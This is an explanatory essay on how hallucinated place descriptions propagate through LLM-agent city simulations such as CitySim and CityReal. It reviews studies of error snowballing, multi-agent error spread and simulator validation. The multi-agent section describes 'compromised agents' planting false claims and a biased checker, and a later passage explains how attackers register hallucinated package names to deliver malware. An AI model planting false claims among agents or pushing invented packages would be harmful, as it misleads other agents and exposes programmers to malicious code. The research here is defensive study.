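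The plus sign in the exponent may be a misprint. With a minus sign, people would travel further to places they liked, which is more realistic, and the café's chance at a distance of 5 would be 75% instead of 41%. Predicting the effect of false appraisals in CitySim would require checking the code, because under the printed formula the same error could attract visitors or drive them away.

Bougie and Watanabe write that the spatial memory also supplies each belief's uncertainty to help the agent choose a place, but the printed formula does not include uncertainty. In that formula, a belief based on one appraisal has the same influence as an equal belief based on ten.

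### CityReal's version

The successor to CitySim removes the odd effect of distance. Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026), in *CityReal*, simulate 3,000 residents of the Tokyo area with GPT-5.4-mini, whereas CitySim used GPT-4o-mini. They give each candidate POI this weight:

weight = exp(β · f) / (1 + D)²

The list f contains the agent's beliefs about affordability, crowding, satisfaction and convenience, each between 0 and 1. The code multiplies each belief by its weight in the list β and adds the results. The distance exponent is always 2, whatever the agent believes.

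For two cafés at the same distance, the distance terms cancel. If they differ only in satisfaction, the chance of choosing the first is:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in satisfaction))

The paper gives neither the values of β nor an update rule, but it describes the belief module as following CitySim's, so a false appraisal may again raise satisfaction by 0.222. If it does, the café's chance would be 56% with β at 1 and 75% with β at 5. In CityReal, an inflated satisfaction score attracts visitors at every distance, as long as the β on satisfaction is positive. With β at 5, a falsely praised café 2.5 units away would be as attractive as a neutral one 1 unit away.

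Other invented details can affect the choice. A made-up remark that prices are slightly high might lower the affordability score, and an imaginary quiet room might improve the crowding score. CityReal also tracks each agent's budget, so a false price could matter more to an agent who has little money left that month.

A false detail can also persist through CityReal's end-of-day reflection. A model reads up to 24 of the agent's memories from the day and proposes up to four lessons about the agent's habits and preferences. One example in the paper is a preference for quiet restaurants after work. The code discards lessons with little evidence, which should filter out a single odd appraisal. However, three visits to the café could produce three descriptions of the same imaginary quiet room, which would look like a pattern. CitySim gradually returns its scores to neutral, but this would not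 weaken reflections because they are text.

Bougie and colleagues tested the accuracy of beliefs about places by giving agents beliefs about some places and having them predict beliefs about others. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest average error of 11 models. This tests how well beliefs transfer between places, but it doesn't test the appraisals that create those beliefs. They also report results by type of place, such as restaurants and parks, but not by popularity, so a low average error could hide large errors about obscure cafés.

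Bougie and colleagues report that the newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, still occasionally hallucinates when appraising "recent, uncommon, or less popular POIs", and warn that this may cause errors in the simulation's results. The CitySim preprint contains a very similar warning. Neither includes a count of hallucinations, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4-mini invents fewer details than GPT-4o-mini did.

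## How an error passes between steps and between agents

An agent's false belief about a café can spread when its code puts the invented description into a later plan or a conversation with another resident, because the description then becomes part of another prompt. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists five places where errors can enter an agent system. An agent can reason badly, call a tool that does not exist, misperceive its surroundings, store or retrieve a wrong memory, or send another agent a false message. The café's imaginary sofas might enter as a misperception, stay in memory and spread through messages. Most of the research reviewed in the survey covers a single pass through these steps, although errors can build up over many passes.

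### Errors that build on an earlier error

Errors can also build up within a single answer, because each token depends on the text before it. Once a model has written that the café has an upstairs room, a sentence about the view from its window becomes more likely. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested models on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified it. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. The researchers then asked about the false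 claims in a new conversation. On average, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%, so the models often had the information they needed to avoid the error. These figures may overstate how well the models recognize their errors, because the right answer to the follow-up questions was usually "no" and a model that tends to answer "no" would do well.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Many later models reason by default before they answer, so these error rates are mainly of historical interest. But the problem persists, and *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models.

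Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, asked three models 200 short questions about obscure facts and selected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one more claim on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

However, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. When the researchers asked the questions again separately, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly. These models did not have the fact, whereas GPT-4 could have identified the false factorisation it was defending. The researchers also chose answers in which more claims followed the error, which may explain some of the improvement, because almost any fresh continuation might have contained fewer errors.

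Asking a model about each of its claims separately could therefore catch a false factorisation, but it would probably not catch the upstairs room.

### A claim passed along a chain

More steps create more opportunities for error but also for correction, so a test has to count both, as *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out. A simple model shows how the two balance. Suppose agents pass a description along a chain, and each agent rewrites it. At each step, a true claim has a 5% chance of becoming false, and a false claim has a 20% chance of being corrected. If f is the share of claims that are false, then:

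new f = 0.05 × (1 − f) + 0.80 × f = 0.05 + 0.75 × f

The share stops changing when f = 0.05 + 0.75f, which gives:

f = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%

Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 20%, whatever the starting point.

| Steps | All claims true at the start | Half false at the start | All false at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 43% | 80% |
| 3 | 12% | 33% | 54% |
| 5 | 15% | 27% | 39% |
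| 10 | 19% | 22% | 25% |

A chain like this makes a bad description better but a good one worse. The 20% chance of correction, which the café's description needs in order to improve, assumes that later agents have some way to tell that a claim is false. If the chance were only 1%, the false share would tend towards 0.05/0.06, or 83%.

The calculation also gives every false claim the same chance of correction, which is unrealistic when all the agents run on one model. Suppose the model has information about half of the claims and corrects those 40% of the time when they are false, but never corrects the other half. The average chance of correction is still 20%, but over many steps the false share tends towards 11% in the first half and 100% in the second, or 56% overall.

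Errors at different steps are not independent. If one agent deletes an imaginary lake from a description of the Lakeview café, the next agent may put it back, because it uses the same model and receives the same name.

A later agent must also give its own information more weight than the text in its prompt. Sadi and colleagues tested this by planting false statements, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, in texts of 9 or 31 lines. They tested nine models with the transformer design that most language models use. All except the smallest repeated the planted falsehood for at least 94% of the longer texts, and they did so nearly as often on questions they had answered correctly without the text. These were small models without chat training, and they were following instructions, given through worked examples in the prompt, to answer only from the text. But a simulation's prompt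 may well contain a similar instruction, since developers want agents to rely on their memories and on what other residents tell them.

### Three agents revising an answer

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The first agent answered a question on one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines or the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

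The researchers split each answer into claims and gave every claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on its similarity to reference facts and a language model's judgment. An answer's score is the average of its claims' scores, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the claims were false.

The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 with three agents. The claim-level results help explain both declines.

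| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Agent 1 to 2 | Agent 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept as a hallucination | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True, but distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Later agents corrected or weakened more than half of the claims and amplified fewer than a tenth. They also damaged some true claims, and a score that measures only hallucination would not count that damage.

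Part of the fall in the score probably reflects which model went last. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third, so the main results can't separate the effect of revision from differences between models. In a further test of all six orders, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so it did better after reading the other models' answers, but the choice of last model clearly affected the score too.

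A single model with retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, scoring about 0.80 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.82 in another. Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs with planted errors and with five or seven agents but report no results for them.

All ten topics are well covered in the models' training data. An agent can therefore detect a mistake in an answer on photosynthesis, but it usually has nothing to check a description of the side-street café against. Correction rates for obscure entities are probably far lower than those in the table.

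### Six agents reading each other's answers

In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) also studied planted errors, with less reassuring results. Jamshidi connected six agents, two each from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and gave them 1,317 questions. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 500 were trivia questions. The agents answered over five rounds, reading their neighbours' previous answers in each round.

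In some runs, one compromised agent inserted false claims in the first round. In others, two agents inserted matching false claims, or the component that checked claims was biased towards accepting false ones. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that were unsupported and incorrect. The table shows how this rate changed when no defence was in place.

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
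|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Two compromised agents | 7.1% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| One compromised agent | 8.2% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| Biased checker | 8.9% | 13.6% | 16.4% |

The rate rose in every round of discussion when errors had been planted, but discussion made almost no difference otherwise. The effect also increased with the number of agents, from 9.4% with three to 15.7% with twelve.

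Jamshidi then compared three networks. In a ring, each agent reads only its neighbors. In a fully connected network, every agent reads every other agent. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have many connections and the rest have few. The reproduction number, a term borrowed from epidemiology, is the estimated number of other agents that adopt a false claim from each agent that makes it. False claims tend to spread when this number is above 1. For example, if five agents read a claim and each has a 25% chance of adopting it, the number is 1.25.

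| Network | Hallucination rate | Last round ÷ first round | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Fully connected | 12.6% | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Scale-free | 13.9% | 1.45 | 1.21 |

False claims spread least in the ring because each answer had few readers. They spread most through hubs, which can pass one error to many agents. But a scale-free network of only six agents can have just one or two hubs, so this is a weak test of how errors would spread among thousands of simulated residents.

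The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, so the directions of the effects are more believable than their sizes. With one compromised agent, the rate rose from 8.2% to 14.6%, a factor of 1.78, but the paper gives the growth factor as 1.28. It gives two rates for the runs without planted errors, 0.6% and 1.8%.

The two studies may be compatible. In the chains, agents revised ordinary answers about well-covered topics, and the errors were the models' own. In the networks, someone had inserted the errors that spread. An invented café description is the model's own error, but like an inserted one, it is specific, confident and hard for the other agents to contradict.

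Checking claims against outside evidence was the most effective single defence Jamshidi tested. It lowered the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 8.9%, compared with 9.7% for giving less weight to unreliable agents and 10.4% for disconnecting them. All three together lowered it to 7.2%. The biased checker was the most damaging attack.

### When agreement is weak evidence

If several agents describe the same upstairs room, a developer might take this as confirmation. The more often a second agent would agree with a false claim, the weaker that confirmation is.

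Suppose an agent makes 100 claims about a café, of which 50 are true. A second agent confirms 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, so it confirms 45 true claims and 10 false ones. A confirmed claim is then 82% likely to be true. If the second agent has the same training as the first and confirms 80% of the false claims, it confirms 40 false claims instead of 10, and a confirmed claim is only 53% likely to be true.

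Using different models did little to reduce hallucinations in Jamshidi's experiment, although it should help. Six copies of GPT-5.3 had a hallucination rate of 14.8%, compared with 10.4% for six copies of Qwen and 8.8% for six copies of DeepSeek. The mixed team's rate was 11.8%, close to the average of the other three. This may be because the agents read each other's answers before giving their own, so their agreement was partly copying. Till and colleagues pooled answers that the models had given separately, and their teams did improve error detection.

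Even models that answer separately can agree on something false, because developers train them on much of the same public text. Software packages are good evidence of this, since anyone can check whether a package exists.

### Invented software packages

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code also suggest packages to install, and sometimes they suggest packages that don't exist.

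In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models suggest software packages that do not exist. According to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, they generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models suggested did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The study found 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which appeared in the output of only one model each.

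Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the suggested names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

None of these models did better than the best one in the earlier study, which had a rate of 3.59%. The gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least for DeepSeek, the only open model in the group.

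The five models invented 2,282 different package names, and 104 of those names were invented by all five. Models guessing independently would rarely arrive at the same name, because so many names are possible. The 104 shared names also came up most often. They make up under 5% of the invented names, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for about 42% of all the times a model suggested an invented package. A programmer who checked one model's suggestion by asking another could easily get the same false name again.

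Churilov suggests two causes but tested neither. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, and every developer's training text may include those pages. Models may also extend a naming pattern to a package that does not follow it. More than half of the 104 names differ by one character from a real package's name, which fits both explanations.

Some of the apparent agreement in earlier versions of the study came from errors in the checking. Churilov first reported 127 shared names, but 26 of these came from correct code and were miscounted because the package's name in the program differed from its name in the registry. This is like counting a real café as invented because the map lists it under another name.

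An invented package name is also a security risk. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker could publish harmful code under a name that models often generate, and a programmer or coding agent might then install it. Such attacks seem uncommon so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. However, the models also generated at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

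If an agent tries to install a package whose name nobody has registered, the installation fails and the agent learns that the package does not exist. An agent in a simulated café can sit on a made-up sofa without getting an error, because nothing in the simulation's code prevents it.

Once someone has registered an invented package name, the installation works, and checking that the package exists no longer catches the mistake. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to code-writing models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the packages their detector flagged existed but were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. To catch those, the detector also had to examine each package's name and registry record.

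## Effects on city simulations, and how to measure them

If many agents hold false beliefs about places, a simulation could also get totals wrong, such as the number of customers at a café. City simulators do get visitor numbers wrong, but invented descriptions are only one possible cause.

### CitySim in Shibuya

Bougie and Watanabe compared CitySim with real data from Shibuya, a district of Tokyo. In one test, they ranked points of interest by agents' visits over a simulated month and compared the ranking with one based on Google Maps ratings. CitySim matched the ratings better than AgentSociety, the open-source simulator it extends, but its agents went to well-known and branded places too often. In another test, they compared a map of simulated crowds with smartphone location data. The densest crowds were in the right places, around stations and along the main shopping streets, but small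 streets sometimes had too few people.

Both errors would leave a side-street café with fewer customers. The researchers attribute the missing crowds to CitySim's formula for choosing destinations, which favours prominent places. They suggest this may reflect the language model's bias towards popular things. They do not link either error to invented appraisals.

Google Maps ratings are a poor substitute for visit counts. The paper does not specify whether it used star ratings or the number of ratings, and neither measures visits. Using the number of ratings could also hide part of a model's bias towards famous places. These places tend to have both many ratings and a lot of training text, so a model that favours them could match the ratings better than it matches real visits.

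A rank correlation also ignores the size of errors. Suppose an area has 1,000 café visits a month, with 400 to a chain branch and 30 to each of 20 small cafés. If a simulation gives the branch 800 visits and each small café 10, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is unchanged, even though the simulation undercounts visits to the small cafés by two thirds.

### Calibration to population totals

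In CityReal, the successor to CitySim, Bougie and colleagues adjust the agents to match statistics about the real population. They do this by adding short instructions, called adapters, to an agent's prompts, such as a mild preference for staying near home. One language model compares the simulation's statistics with the targets and proposes a change for a group of agents, and another writes the adapters. The program then tests them in a short simulation with 500 agents. A tree search repeats this process up to 20 times, building on the changes that worked best. Each of the other 2,500 agents receives the adapters of the most similar calibrated agent.

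The search tries to minimise this score:

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K)^(1/K) × penalties

Each r is the remaining error on one measure divided by the error without adapters. If one error falls to a quarter and another stays the same, the score is √(0.25 × 1), or 0.5, before penalties. The penalties apply if agents behave implausibly or become too alike.

The measures include trip distances, the time between trips, transport modes, flows between parts of the city, trip purposes and wake-up times, but none concerns an individual venue. In the example of the chain and the 20 small cafés, the simulation could match them all, because the visits have the same purpose and end in the same area whichever café the agent picks.

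The researchers also removed parts of CityReal one at a time. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated use of time and transport and survey data after each removal. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| Version | Time use | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Full CityReal | 0.0016 | 0.0021 |
| Without the belief module | 0.0038 | 0.0035 |
| Without calibration | 0.066 | 0.058 |

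Removing the agents' beliefs increased the divergence slightly, while removing calibration increased it about 41-fold for time use and 28-fold for transport. Agents with no beliefs about places match the time-use and transport totals almost as well, so a good match is very weak evidence that the beliefs are true.

CityReal's visit counts in Shibuya also matched Google Maps ratings better than CitySim's did. Bougie and colleagues credit this partly to agents' budgets, which send people with different incomes to different places and keep them from crowding into the most popular ones. But they don't report a Shibuya test without budgets, and CityReal also differs from CitySim in other ways, such as its calibration and its formula for choosing destinations. They report a good match between simulated and real crowds but give no separate result for small streets.

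### Plausible and realistic movement

*When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026), an independent test with more detailed movement data, compares AgentSociety and a reconstruction of CitySim with real movements in Greater Paris and Shanghai. The Paris data come from GPS devices and travel diaries that 3,337 residents kept for a week. The Shanghai data contain hourly phone locations for 58,502 people over ten days. The researchers selected about 500 people from each dataset, created a matching number of agents and ran each simulation three times.

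For Shanghai, they also selected a second group of 500 real people. Two groups from the same city always differ a little by chance, so the difference between the two real groups shows how small an error a simulation could reasonably achieve. Paris had too few suitable people left for a second group.

The table gives the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real movements. For trips, this is the average change in length needed to turn one distribution into the other. A person's range is roughly how far their visits typically are from the centre of their activity.

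| Measure | Paris, AgentSociety | Paris, rebuilt CitySim | Shanghai, AgentSociety | Shanghai, rebuilt CitySim | Shanghai, second real group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip distance (km) | 14.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Range (km) | 7.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Trip duration (minutes) | 24.4 | 24.3 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| Time at each place (hours) | 4.0 | 30.2 | 4.8 | 36.4 | 0.3 |

All the simulation errors were much larger than the difference between the two real groups. The rebuilt CitySim had more realistic trip distances than AgentSociety, but its agents stayed in one place far too long. The researchers think this is partly because agents' hobbies and goals made them search for very specific places, such as bird-spotting sites instead of parks. Decisions took longer and agents spent more time at home. The error also varied greatly between the Paris runs.

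The simulations got many broad patterns right. Agents made many short trips and few long ones, and in Paris AgentSociety had about the right mix of visit purposes, apart from too little shopping. Its Paris agents tended to go to the right areas, but the busiest time in an area was often 3 to 12 hours off. Simulated agents usually visited only two places a day, such as home and work, whereas real people's days were more varied. An individual agent's day could look sensible even though the population's movements were wrong.

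The researchers also measured how much simulated flows between areas overlapped with real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With areas of about five square kilometres, the overlap in Shanghai was 0.135 for AgentSociety and 0.054 for the rebuilt CitySim. Even the two real groups overlapped by only 0.297, because 500 people cover few of the possible routes. The rebuilt CitySim scored 0.270 in Paris, which might be close to the best possible score there.

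These results may not apply fully to the original CitySim. Its code is not public, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description, and they used Qwen2.5 32B as the language model instead of GPT-4o-mini. Their token counts imply about 200 million tokens a day for 1,000 agents, while the CityReal paper reports 16.7 million for CitySim. This twelvefold difference suggests that the two programs call the model in quite different ways.

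### Errors that better descriptions would not fix

*When Plausible Is Not Realistic* reports several problems that are unrelated to how a model describes a place. In AgentSociety, the code could choose a destination from every point of interest on the map, even if it was far away or unrelated to what the agent needed, so a hungry agent could end up somewhere that served no food. The researchers corrected this in the rebuilt CitySim. The correction reduced the errors in trip distance, but they remained well above the difference between real groups.

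The map was also poor. Of the 223,149 points of interest that OpenStreetMap listed for Greater Paris, 57% were benches, bicycle parking, waste baskets, recycling points or post boxes, leaving about 95,000 other places. An agent cannot visit a café that is missing from the map, even if a model could describe it accurately.

The researchers added 178,884 places from another source, Overture Maps. This raised the correlation between the number of places in each part of the region and the number in an official French inventory from 0.55 to 0.80. They report no simulation on the improved map, so the effect on agents' movements is unknown.

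Travel rules can also cause errors. AgentSociety sometimes gave car trips a fixed duration regardless of the route. The rebuilt CitySim uses the formula as printed, which penalizes distance more for well-liked places, although the researchers describe the formula as letting those places attract longer trips.

Even with good maps and rules, a model may have wrong assumptions about how people in different neighbourhoods travel. Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026), using phone location data for 8,756 small census areas in Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. Models from eight families received each area's population statistics and features such as its density and access to public transport. They then predicted whether residents would score low, medium or high on eight measures of movement, including distance travelled and the variety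 of places visited.

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best language model for each measure and city averaged 43.5% accuracy, while ordinary statistical models trained on local data averaged 58.0%. The language models therefore had some useful information but missed much of what could be predicted from the same features.

Abrar and colleagues also examined the assumptions of Gemma 3 27B, the best language model on most measures. It tended to give each feature the same effect in every city and on every measure. For example, in all 25 cases with a clear trend, it associated a larger share of Black residents with less movement. It associated a larger share of Asian residents with more movement in all 25 clear cases, although a regression on the real data usually found the opposite. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the regression held other features constant and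 the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

The prompts named the metropolitan area but not the neighbourhood, so the audit did not test whether models invent facts about particular places. But its results suggest that agents could go to the wrong places even if every description in the simulation were accurate.

### Three explanations for a wrong visit count

A simulation could send too few people to the side-street café for several reasons. The model may have invented an unattractive description of it. Agents may prefer famous places even when all the descriptions are accurate. Or the map and movement rules may keep agents away from the street, for example because nearby shops are missing from the map.

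Bougie and Watanabe's findings in Shibuya do not distinguish between these explanations. Some of the preference for famous places may come from CitySim's code, which gives the model a list of popular areas. Chen and colleagues found that models choosing from a list of real restaurants favored those with many reviews, so such a preference can exist without any invented restaurants.

Invented flattering details, such as sofas and homemade cake, should bring obscure cafés too many visitors, at least at short distances. CitySim had too few people in small streets, so such details may have partly hidden a stronger preference for famous places. Vague or unflattering inventions would reduce visits instead. Researchers can't tell which happened without counting the inventions and measuring their effect on the scores.

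None of the tests of CitySim and CityReal described above isolates the effect of invented descriptions. The closest is the experiment that removed the belief module. In CitySim, this lowered the average rating of agents' mobility from 4.14 to 3.75 out of 5, so beliefs seem to affect behaviour. But removing the module removes accurate beliefs along with false ones. The ratings also came from GPT-4o, which judged how human the behaviour seemed, so an agent that visited a café for a cheesecake it doesn't sell could still be rated highly.

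### A test that swaps the descriptions

A better test would run the same simulation several times and change only the descriptions of places. The agents, map, movement rules and any calibration would stay the same. The table shows what four versions of the simulation would give the model before it appraises the side-street café.

| Version | Information about the café |
|---|---|
| Verified | Eight counter seats, curry and coffee, noisy at lunchtime, closed on Mondays |
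| Model-written | An upstairs room, sofas and baked cheesecake, which a model invented from the café's name before the run |
| Name only | The name, category and address |
| Shuffled | The verified description of another real café |

The descriptions should have the same format and a similar length, so that a difference in visits does not simply reflect how much text the model received. The verified version should list facts missing from the records as "no record".

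Comparing the verified and shuffled versions would show whether descriptions affect visits. If each café's visits stay about the same when it has another café's description, inaccurate descriptions probably have little effect on visit counts. They could still affect other results, such as agents' opinions of a place.

The name-only version is probably closest to what happens in CitySim when a POI description contains little information. With only a name, the model may invent different details at each visit, whereas in the model-written version every agent receives the same invented description. If the model-written version gives a larger error, shared inventions are probably more harmful than varying ones.

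To measure the effect on obscure places, a developer could sort cafés into bands by their real number of visits and compare each band's share of simulated visits. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Popularity band | Real visits | Verified | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 50% | 56% | 62% |
| Middle | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Least popular | 20% | 16% | 12% |

When the model is given only the cafés' names, the least popular cafés' share of simulated visits is 8 percentage points too low. Adding verified descriptions halves that error, so the rest must have another cause.

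Band totals can hide errors about individual cafés. If the developer shuffles descriptions only within a band, one obscure café may gain the customers that another loses, while the band's total stays the same. A second measure would detect this:

share of visits that moved = ½ × Σ |a − b|

Here a and b are a café's shares of all visits in two versions, and the sum covers every café. If two cafés have 60% and 40% of visits in one version and 40% and 60% in the other, the result is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so 20% of visits moved.

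Two further versions could separate the other explanations. One would keep the verified descriptions but replace each name with a neutral label, such as "Café 417". If visits to famous places fall towards their real level, the model was responding to the names. The other would fix every belief at its neutral value of 0.5, so that visits depend only on the map, the movement rules and the choice of area. The causes may interact, so their separate effects might not add up to the total error. For instance, better descriptions could have a larger effect once the map contains more small cafés.

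The real visit counts should come from phone locations or sales records. Using Google Maps ratings instead would make the test less sensitive to the bias it is meant to detect. The developer should also check a sample of appraisals from each band for invented details. Otherwise, a small difference between versions could mean either that invented details are harmless or that the model invented very few.

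Chance limits what the test can detect. If 1,000 agents each visit a café every third day, they make 10,000 visits in a month. For a band with 20% of those visits, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 40 visits, which is 0.4 percentage points. It would be larger in practice because agents return to cafés they like, but a difference of 4 points should still be visible. A café with an average of two visits a month could easily get none or four, so conclusions about individual cafés would need many more agents. Running each version several times would show how much results vary when nothing has changed.

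Bougie and colleagues estimate that simulating 1,000 agents for a day in CityReal costs $6.76 in model fees. At that rate, five 30-day runs of each of the four main versions would cost about $4,100. The rebuilt CitySim would probably cost more because it uses more tokens, but its results would be easier to check because it records every prompt, response and visited place.

### Simulators built on real data

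Basing more of the agents' behaviour on real data can also reduce a simulator's errors. Xia, Kuang and Hu did this for a simulation of Philadelphia during a heatwave in July 2024 (*Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, 2026). They gave AgentSociety's agents census profiles and typical daily routines from a national time-use survey. The agents' prompts included the probability of each activity at the current hour, but agents could depart from the routine if they had a reason.

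Without these data, employed agents spent much of the day eating and sleeping and almost none of it working. Adding them raised the correlation between simulated and real activities on normal days from 0.53 to 0.91, which is unsurprising because the real activities came from the same survey as the routines. The heatwave test was stronger because it used a separate survey of 603 residents that the agents' prompts did not draw on. In that test, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.84.

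People do much the same things during a heatwave as on a normal day, so agents could score well without reacting much to the heat. Xia and colleagues also measured how much activities changed. With real data, the simulated change was 46% as large as the change in the surveys, compared with about 21% without the data. This measures the size of the response but does not show that agents changed the right activities. The largest remaining errors were in work or study and in travel.

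These results support the common criticism that such simulations can produce behaviour that looks sensible for each agent but is wrong for the population. Larooij and Törnberg (2026), in a critical review cited by Xia and colleagues, call validation "the central challenge" for the field. The Philadelphia study validated what agents did and when, but not where they went, so it would not detect an agent's false belief about a café.

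Hu, Adornetto and colleagues (2025), in *Graph RAG as Human Choice Model*, used records of individual trips in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and San Francisco. For each simulated traveller, their program searches a small set of real trips for those made by similar people with similar needs. It weights each past choice by multiplying the similarities. Suppose one similar traveller walked, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and another drove, with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The weights are 0.36 and 0.24, so the program estimates a 60% chance of walking. A language model then adjusts this estimate for conditions such as the weather.

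With only 50 real trips as reference data, this method predicted transport choices and trip durations better than the language model alone. Ordinary machine-learning methods caught up as the data grew, and with more than about 100 trips a small neural network did better. The method also tended to leave out uncommon choices, such as on-demand car services and trips of more than 40 minutes. A similar method for choosing cafés might leave out those with few recorded visits, even if it never fabricated anything about them.

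*GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) simulates the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima without using descriptions of places. It creates 196,608 residents from census data and uses real maps to assign them homes, schools and workplaces. Before the simulation starts, Gemma 3 27B scores types of activity, such as shopping or a casual walk, for people of different ages and occupations. It also scores possible sequences of activities for the day and how much a destination's nearness and cost should matter. The program turns these scores into probabilities and stores them in tables. During the simulation, agents draw from the tables instead of calling the model, which avoids about 19 million calls per simulated day.

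Even with real population data, the median simulated commute was 10.1 km, compared with 5.0 km in mobile phone data. The comparison is approximate because the phone data came from an undisclosed region and the researchers had to align it with their map by hand. They attribute the difference to the way their code assigns workplaces, which involves no descriptions of places and produces too few short commutes.

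In GenWorld, the language model never writes about a particular café, so it cannot invent a sofa or a cheesecake for one. But this also means a real café's good curry or lunchtime noise cannot affect whether an agent comes back.
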